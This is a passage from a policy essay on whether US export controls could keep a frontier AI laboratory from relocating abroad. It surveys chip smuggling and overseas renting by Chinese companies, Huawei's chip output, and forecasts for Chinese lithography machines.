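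Woodruff expects a backlash even against gradual moves, and says a Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. That rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, applied the requirement only to American companies that sought "universal validated end user" status, which would let them build data centers in most of the world without asking permission for each one. These companies had to keep at least 50 percent of their controlled AI chips in the United States and at least 75 percent in the United States and approved allied countries, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described one aim as "keeping frontier training at home".

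A company that sent all its new chips abroad would have reached that limit within eight months. But the test counted the chips of the company that held the status, usually a cloud provider. Amazon could have kept half its chips in America while one of its customers did all its training abroad. The rule would therefore have kept a lot of compute in the country, but not necessarily any particular laboratory.

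In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. No other general requirement has replaced it. The Commerce Department still controls who gets chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but a company that built gradually in Britain or Norway would not need a license.

However, the November rule kept one part of the earlier rule, according to Morrison Foerster: the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still extends to every destination in the world. Moving a chip from one foreign country to another, or handing it to a new user in the same country, can therefore still require American permission.

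Governments have less control over how chips are used once they are in place. The November rule gives data centers that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to future chips is a serious threat to an operator that wants to grow, but much less of a threat to one that already has all the chips it needs.

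The American government also has power over foreign data centers owned by American companies. Microsoft, for example, would have to obey an American order to stop serving a tenant at its European data centers. A gradual exit would succeed only if the AI company rented from foreign owners, who hold a much smaller share of the world's AI compute. Moving to data centers in orbit, which several companies are considering, wouldn't be an easy way to avoid government control either. The export regulations don't treat a launch into space as an export, but American companies need a government license to launch.

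### An ally as host

The United States does not require a license to export AI chips to most of its close allies. Even the AI Diffusion Rule let chips go without individual permission to 18 of them, including Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. To stop a laboratory from moving to one of these countries, Washington would have to restrict the laboratory itself or impose export controls on an ally.

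In the summer of 2026, after the United States restricted Anthropic, Austrian politicians wrote to the European Union proposing that it offer the company a "new home" (Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*). Austria was not among the 18 countries. The United States was already relaxing its restrictions when they wrote, and Anthropic has stayed.

Woodruff thinks the US government would block a move even to an ally, and that it could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and denying the company American cloud services instead of punishing the host. The United States has pressed allies hard before, threatening foreign companies with penalties for trading with Iran. Most large European companies withdrew even though their governments wanted them to stay.

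That precedent may only partly apply, because some of the likely hosts control chokepoints themselves. If a laboratory moved to the Netherlands and Washington cut off its chips, the Dutch government could hold up export licenses for ASML's machines, which American factories also need. Iran's trading partners had nothing comparable to withhold. I expect both governments would look for a settlement, perhaps one in which the laboratory moved and accepted American conditions.

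### Judges and presidents

Export controls are hard to fight in court. The 2018 act exempts them from the statute that companies normally use to challenge regulations, so an AI company would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company might claim that the government was punishing it for its opinions, an argument that has already persuaded one judge in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

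Orders under IEEPA are more vulnerable in court. In September 2020 a federal judge stopped President Trump's ban on new downloads of TikTok hours before it was to begin, partly because the law exempts informational materials. A laboratory couldn't claim that exemption for chips, but it could for model weights, and nobody knows how the courts would rule.

The Supreme Court decided in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Woodruff considers that ruling different because tariffs are taxes, whereas an order to stop a company from leaving would forbid its transactions. This is a fair reading, since the act expressly allows a president to block and prohibit transactions and does not mention tariffs. Still, a judge could suspend such an order for weeks or months, which is long enough to send a few files abroad but not to move 14,000 racks.

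A bigger gap in the argument is that a president may not want to stop the company. GAO found in May 2026 that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But GAO can't make Commerce enforce anything, as Rosenbaum and Levitt observe in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Commerce can also exempt a single company from license requirements. In July 2026 it gave G42, the Emirati partner in OpenAI's Abu Dhabi project, license-free access to advanced American AI technology, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

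Woodruff replies that chip sales abroad bring profits and jobs to American companies, while a laboratory's departure would bring almost none. That is true of a complete departure, but a president might favor a laboratory that promised to keep some jobs in California and buy American chips for its new home. This would be most likely if Congress or a state had passed the law the laboratory wanted to escape, and the president had opposed it. The president could then undermine the law simply by granting export licenses.

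The same government can also turn against a company quickly. Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, lists its clashes with the US government as a business risk in its prospectus, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). Going public would also make it harder for Anthropic to leave quietly, since it would have to disclose its plans to shareholders.

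### How Shell and Philip Morris moved

Shell moved its headquarters and tax residence from The Hague to London within about ten weeks of announcing the plan in November 2021. In May of that year, a Dutch court had ordered it to cut its carbon emissions by 45 percent by 2030. Shell attributed the move to its share structure and Dutch taxes, and in December shareholders approved it with more than 99 percent of the votes cast. The Dutch government was unhappy but had no power to stop it. Some members of parliament wanted an exit tax on departing companies, but it did not become law in time.

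Shell's move was easy because its fields and platforms in Nigeria, the Gulf of Mexico and Brazil stayed where they were, and no equipment had to cross a border. The country best able to interfere with Shell's production was therefore the one with the wells. When Shell tried to sell its onshore business in Nigeria, the Nigerian regulator refused the deal in October 2024, but the government approved it two months later.

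Tobacco companies can move production too. In 2008 the American company Altria split off its foreign business as Philip Morris International, which ran its operations from Switzerland. This separated the foreign business from most of the lawsuits that Altria faced at home, and from the federal tobacco regulation that Congress passed a year later. Altria also closed a large factory in North Carolina and moved the factory's export production to plants in Europe. It needed no export license for any of this, because cigarette machines are not controlled goods and a brand can change owners by contract. Manufacturers in Germany and Italy sell the machines worldwide.

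A frontier laboratory could make the same move about as easily as Shell did, apart from the tax bill, but it would gain much less. Most of its compute would still be in the United States, under the control of the government it was trying to leave, just as Shell's Nigerian wells remained under Nigeria's control. To copy Philip Morris, it would need export licenses for the machines.

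## How many controlled chips reach buyers who are barred from them?

American export controls on China come closest to testing the chokepoint argument. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips from a country that wants them badly, can pay for them and doesn't forbid its own dealers to trade them. A single laboratory that had moved to a small country would be less able to get around the controls, although enforcers might also watch it less closely.

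Controlled chips have reached Chinese users through licensed sales, smuggling and rentals in other countries. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute but a third of China's. Chinese companies probably also rented at least that much compute abroad, and most of these rentals were legal until November 2026.

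### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule required a license for chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that computed as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover those chips.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H100's rated speed. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth, but together these chips matched the speed of only about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 as well, then lifted the restriction in July. During those months, dealers in China reportedly sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. Legal H20 sales did not recover, because the Chinese government restricted imports.

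In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a far stronger chip that matches the H100 in rated speed, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell it case by case in January 2026, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, stayed off limits.

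The Commerce Department tightened the policy again on November 16, 2026, when it issued its rule on remote access to chips. A day later, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

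The controls have changed often. Most of the available estimates end in 2025 and cover a period in which Washington tightened the rules, loosened them and did little about renting.

### Licensed sales that mostly didn't happen

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them had been as fast as the H200, their total computing power would have exceeded that of all the chips smugglers are thought to have delivered by the end of 2025.

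Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had so far been "trivial", as *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports. About ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy them. Reluctance in Washington doesn't explain the small shipments, since Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

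Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia stopped these sales without giving a reason, and its forecast for the next quarter includes none, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

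China had been refusing most H200 deliveries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes this to Beijing's wish to build demand for Chinese chips. The low figure for licensed sales is therefore poor evidence that American control works, because the American government was willing to allow the sales for most of 2026. A small country that wanted to host a frontier laboratory would have no chip industry to protect and would presumably take every chip it could get.

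### Counting smuggled chips as they leave and as they arrive

Smuggled chips usually pass through an intermediary outside China, which buys servers as if for its own use and sends them on. The chips must first leave the legitimate supply chain and then be sold to a Chinese user. Epoch AI modeled each stage separately. Both models estimate the same quantity, so their estimates should be similar.

The first model starts from diverted shipments alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's analysts counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in these allegations, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equal to some 141,000 H100s, to a company that sent servers on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that arrived.

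The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it checked Megaspeed's data centers. The missing 50,000, equal to about 111,000 H100s, may be in China or elsewhere. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025, and Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips. But Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and the Justice Department is still investigating. Almost 40 percent of the alleged total therefore depends on an unproven case. To account for this, Epoch AI varies the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China across its simulations, with zero as the lowest value.

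The analysts then had to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. In simplified form:

Chips smuggled = chips in known cases that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Nobody has measured it. Suppose the known cases delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents, after discounting false or exaggerated allegations. If investigators and reporters find 80 percent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full model gives almost the same spread, with a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

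Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of about 25 percent, partly because researchers have found rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It assumes that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through company records. This is plausible, but tax evaders and server dealers face different investigators. Epoch AI also gives two different upper limits for the detection rate, 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a note.

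The second model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, many of them small. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger dealers during the H20 ban, when one company reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, it also assumed that dealers handle only about 82 percent of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

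Epoch AI combined the models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model because indictments give specific quantities. This gives the published estimate of 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval because the models' errors often offset each other, but this works fully only if the errors are unrelated. Some of the same chips appear in both models, and both depend on what journalists found, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

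Other estimates fall in the same range, though they aren't independent. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also took much of its resale model from the CNAS work. Its total is higher than Zakaria's mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about two and a half H100s. The Blackwells are also why its estimate of smuggled compute tripled from 2024 to 2025 while the number of chips rose by only two-thirds.

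There is no comparable estimate for 2026. The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen sharply to $2.8 million by November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The increase suggests that supply has become tighter, though growing demand could also explain it.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. It can rent time on a server in Malaysia or Japan, send its data and code over the internet and download the finished model. American rules mostly allowed this until November 2026, and an Nvidia spokesman quoted by The Decoder said they permitted such clouds "by design".

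Some of these arrangements are very large. ByteDance planned to use a cluster of 36,000 Blackwell processors in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, that Aolani Cloud would own. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The cluster would equal roughly 90,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's entire Horinger campus. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, and that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often sign contracts for five to seven years.

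People in the data center business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train their models abroad and run them at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). This division makes sense because training is more demanding. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model prompted the Commerce Department to start mapping how Chinese companies rent chips.

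The department had almost no data to start from because cloud companies don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower limits. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China or to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and a further adjustment for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of the deals that journalists have reported.

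King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit. Nobody has found signs that Chinese customers rented several million chips, which would have shown up in revenue and electricity use. A simulation by ChinaTalk's analysts gave about 1 million. Both figures cover a period up to early 2026, and rental capacity was growing quickly. Contracted data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor alone rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, although not all of it serves Chinese customers.

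In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat remote access like a physical export, but by August the Senate had not passed it. In November the administration issued a rule on remote access under existing export law. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, even though the bureau is responsible for export controls.

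The rule applies to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos. This could become a loophole, because a company like ByteDance legitimately needs large numbers of chips to run them.

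The deadline for existing operators is in mid-February 2027, so it's too early to know how much rented compute Chinese companies will lose. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecasts that the new restrictions will cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Those figures include some sales unrelated to China, but even the lower one is more than 17 times the value of the hardware in the Supermicro case. If the forecast is roughly right, renting had become a much larger route than smuggling.

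Renting is also the easier route to close. A smuggled chip sits in a building the United States can't inspect and will work for years whatever the US government decides, whereas a rented chip stays with an owner who wants to keep buying from Nvidia and can cut off a customer within minutes. But the owner has to know who the customer is, and a Chinese company could rent through a front company in another country. That works better for a few hundred chips than for 36,000, because few companies outside the industry's largest could plausibly use so many.

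### How much of the shortage the leaks made up

Epoch AI's comparison of smuggled and legal chips implies that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories.

| Source of compute for Chinese companies | H100-equivalents | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | About 1.2 million | 5 to 6% |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | About 3% |
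| Renting abroad | Probably 670,000 to 1 million | 3 to 5% |
| Total | About 2.5 to 2.9 million | 11 to 13% |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a check based on demand. It estimates that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the work they appear to do. A colleague of the author counted supply and got nearly the same number, and the two did not compare results until they had finished. The author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

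Judging the controls also requires knowing how much compute China would have had without them. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few other newly restricted countries had provided 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. If Chinese companies had kept a share that large, they would have had about 4.4 to 5.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Legal imports and domestic production gave them 1.2 million, leaving a shortage of 3.2 to 4.3 million. Smuggling and renting together filled 30 to 50 percent of that shortage.

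That is close to the leakage rate for oil, perhaps by coincidence. The calculation is fragile, since American companies' spending on chips has grown so fast that China might have lost share even without export controls, which would make the shortage smaller and the leakage rate higher. But the split between the two routes is still informative. Smuggling filled only 15 to 20 percent of the shortage, and the rest of the leakage came from a practice that the United States had chosen not to forbid.

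Chinese developers do seem to feel the shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading companies in 2026, concludes that a lack of compute is holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry, which fits the total above, since that total is close to OpenAI's share of 10 to 15 percent. How far Chinese companies can replace the missing chips with their own or manage with fewer is a separate question.

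### Do chips go to whoever pays most, as Russian oil does?

The policy researcher David Manheim argued in 2025 that chip controls can't do much, because banning something usually works like putting a large tax on it. Chips will go wherever they earn the most, and smuggling will continue as long as it is very profitable. In Manheim's view, Western governments can't keep chips from willing buyers, just as they can't keep everyone from buying Russian oil. They can only raise the price a little, with increasing effort. And since nearly all AI work can be done remotely, a company that can't import chips will rent them elsewhere.

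Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, replied that oil has nothing like the chokepoints in chipmaking. He argued that renting chips isn't a full substitute for owning them, because it costs more, the supply is less certain and the customer has less control over how the cluster is set up. Chinese companies also can't form the close partnerships with American cloud companies that OpenAI and Anthropic have, and the United States could cut off large-scale renting whenever it wanted.

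Another critic thought Manheim was setting the wrong standard, because controls don't have to stop every chip. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, it can run ten times as many AI agents even when the models are equally good. The critic also pointed out that sanctions had hurt Russia even though it kept exporting oil, because Russian crude sold for $15 to $20 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, throughout 2024 and 2025.

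Manheim conceded that chips are less interchangeable than he had assumed, partly because a buyer can't fully check a chip for hidden backdoors, and that Chinese companies have trouble getting large amounts of compute. He came to think that export controls probably matter, but still doubted that it matters much where chips are made. He also still expected buyers to get around embargoes by smuggling or by leasing through others.

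The figures on Russian oil support Manheim's description of oil better than his conclusion about chips. Sanctions changed Russia's customers and income but hardly changed how much oil it pumped. By the Energy Institute's count, Russia produced about 10.8 million barrels a day in 2025, nearly as much as before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Europe stopped buying most of it, and India and China bought more. Russia sold its oil at a discount of roughly a fifth or a quarter, which the war with Iran has probably reduced since, because refiners that lost Gulf oil had fewer alternatives.

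However, the governments that imposed the sanctions wanted the oil to keep flowing, because they feared that losing Russia's exports altogether would raise fuel prices at home. The G7's price cap, introduced in December 2022, let Western companies ship and insure Russian crude as long as it sold for less than $60 a barrel. Russian oil is therefore weak evidence about how an embargo would work on a product that these governments are willing to withhold.

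Oil sanctions on Russia also differ because they target a seller, whereas chip controls target a buyer. Russia owns its wells, and no foreign government can stop it from pumping. China has to buy Nvidia's chips, and a smuggler has to get each one out of a supply chain whose companies could lose their business if they took part. Smugglers' supply in the leakage formula is therefore not very elastic, and prices reflect this. Epoch AI lists both the manufacturer's price and the Chinese resale price for two smuggled batches. One cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, and the other cost $50 million and sold for $103 million. Chinese buyers paid 28 percent extra for the first and 106 percent extra for the second, and they still got far fewer chips than they wanted.

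Manheim has been closer to right about renting than Grunewald. Tencent and ByteDance rented on a huge scale despite the drawbacks, and their spending drew chips to Malaysia and Japan much as Manheim predicted. But Grunewald was right that renting gave Washington power over them, and a company with a seven-year contract for foreign chips may now lose access to them in three months.

Oil and chips also differ in how much of the product has to be in one place. A refinery can mix a thousand small cargoes of smuggled crude, but a frontier training site needs its chips together, and most of the smuggling deals reporters have described were far too small to supply one. All the chips smuggled into China through 2025 provided about as much compute as one American laboratory, Musk's xAI, had at the time, but they were spread among many buyers. By late November 2026 a single site, Colossus 2, had more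 than twice that total. A laboratory cut off from legal supply could probably buy enough smuggled chips to run a good model for a modest number of customers. To build a frontier-size training site, it would have to repeat the largest known smuggling case, which ended in an indictment, about ten times.

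## How soon could China make the chips and machines it cannot buy?

A country that can't buy or smuggle enough chips can try to make them, and China has got further with this than any other country outside the American alliances. If American developers gave up frontier AI, Chinese companies would be far more likely to replace them than a rogue laboratory in a small country would, because they already build models near the frontier and their government wants them to succeed. But in 2026 Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, will supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and much of Huawei's supply relies on foreign memory. China probably won't make enough of its own machines for 7-nanometer chips until the early or mid-2030s, and EUV machines will probably take several years longer.

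### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

In a study of Huawei that it updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips this year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so the average Ascend does as much computing as 0.59 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip as much as 3.9. The two gaps multiply:

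Gap in units: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9

Gap per chip: 3.9 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 6.6

Gap in total compute: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, Huawei produces only 6 percent as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's AI compute production at about 80 percent, with Cambricon and other Chinese companies making the rest. That would bring the Chinese total to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

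These figures compare chips' specifications, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because its software is much less mature. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better on tasks limited by memory speed. If its new Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

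Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will link up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this matters.

### Why memory runs short first

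Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on where Huawei gets its memory. Multiplying the number of chips in each group by their rated speed roughly shows how much computing power each memory source supports.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | About 330,000 |
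| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

About two-fifths of the computing power therefore relies on foreign HBM, and most of that comes from a stockpile that is running out. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American restrictions on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share this year. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

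Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage. To run a language model, a chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory. Huawei made one version of the Ascend 950 for the first stage, with slower memory that is easier to get, and saves its scarce HBM for a version meant for the second stage.

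China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. To see what this would allow, Epoch AI calculated how much compute Huawei could produce if it used only Chinese HBM, and split Nvidia's lead into two parts:

Lead in compute = lead in usable HBM × lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM

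2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The 2026 lead is much larger here than 25-fold because the calculation leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and chips with ordinary memory. By 2028 China has far more memory, but each gigabyte supports much less computing in a Huawei chip than in an Nvidia chip. The main constraint therefore begins to shift from memory to processors.

### Why better processors are hard to make without EUV

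SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines. It gets fine detail from DUV machines by multipatterning, or exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

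SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser. Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' performance by 2028, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Larger packages fail more often, and each failure wastes more good parts.

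In the longer run, Huawei hopes to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phones because their smaller processors are less likely to contain defects. By Epoch AI's figures, a defect density that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone processors working would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter AI dies working. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only 1 or 2 percent of the large ones. Testing dies before stacking them would avoid some of this waste. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits in 2028.

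With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also tested a case with an implausibly large amount of smuggling, in which Huawei gets ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese factories. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia's 2028 output is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how much memory it will put on each chip, but without smuggling it stays more than twenty times Huawei's across Epoch AI's range of estimates.

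Epoch AI roughly estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would require China's memory factories to process 2 million wafers a month, but some analysts expect 1.4 million. Scaling the estimate down in proportion gives about 8 to 13 million.

### How much China could build if others stopped

Nvidia's output is the right comparison for a race between the United States and China. But a government considering a halt to its own frontier AI development also needs to know how much compute China could build during that halt.

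Huawei's 2026 output would fill about 60 percent of a data center the size of Colossus 2. But Huawei sells its chips to many customers, and it designed half of them for processing prompts, not for training. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, a single year's output would fill eight to twelve such sites and equal half to four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output.

If the frontier elsewhere stayed where it is today, China might reach a similar scale with its own chips in about four years, or somewhat later if its memory factories grow more slowly. If the frontier kept moving, China would still be far behind in 2030. A halt in the United States would therefore remove much of the chip gap's protection.

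This also assumes that SMIC can keep making processors, which it does largely on machines from ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project, and Chinese factories that aren't under tighter restrictions can still buy one immersion model that can make 7-nanometer chips. Huawei's chips will depend partly on Dutch equipment until China can replace those machines.

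### Forecasting from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast estimates when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. A machine that produces a few working chips under controlled conditions doesn't count. Immersion DUV machines must be capable of 7-nanometer production, and EUV machines must be capable of 5-nanometer production.

The forecasters estimated each date in two ways. One was to take the time the world industry needed to get from its first efforts to commercial production and add it to the year China began. EUV took 23 years, which puts Chinese commercial production in 2038 if counted from 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made it a goal, or 2044 if counted from 2021, when serious work began.

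They also compared China's prototypes with ASML's past machines. They judged the EUV prototype in Shenzhen roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC used EUV to make 5-nanometer chips 12 to 14 years after those machines, and the same gap from 2025 would bring China to that stage in 2037 to 2039. For DUV, they compared a 2025 prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a model capable of making 7-nanometer chips eight years later, and TSMC began commercial production at 7 nanometers three years after that.

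| Milestone | Counting from the start of Chinese efforts | Matching China's latest machine to ASML's |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometer chips | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometer chips | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

ASML's history may be a poor guide to how fast a follower can go. Nobody in 1991 was racing to reach 7 nanometers. Chipmakers moved to each new generation when they could sell it, so those decades partly reflect the market's pace, not just the difficulty of the machine. China knows which designs worked, has hired some of the people who built them and has repeatedly hacked ASML. The latest round of its national chip fund is to invest about $48 billion, including in lithography. AI could also speed up the work, and the forecasters consider its effect a large source of uncertainty.

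Other differences favor ASML, which could rely on suppliers that already led the world. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings used with DUV and have barely begun to develop coatings for EUV. If one essential part lags, China has to delay the whole machine or depend on imports.

People in the industry give a similar range. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Commercial EUV machines could come much later, since ASML's own were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years. A group of Chinese academics and chip executives has proposed that by 2030 China should have stable production at 14 nanometers and a trial line at 7 nanometers, both with domestic equipment. If China met that target, large-scale 7-nanometer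 production in the early 2030s would be plausible.

### The machines that appeared in July

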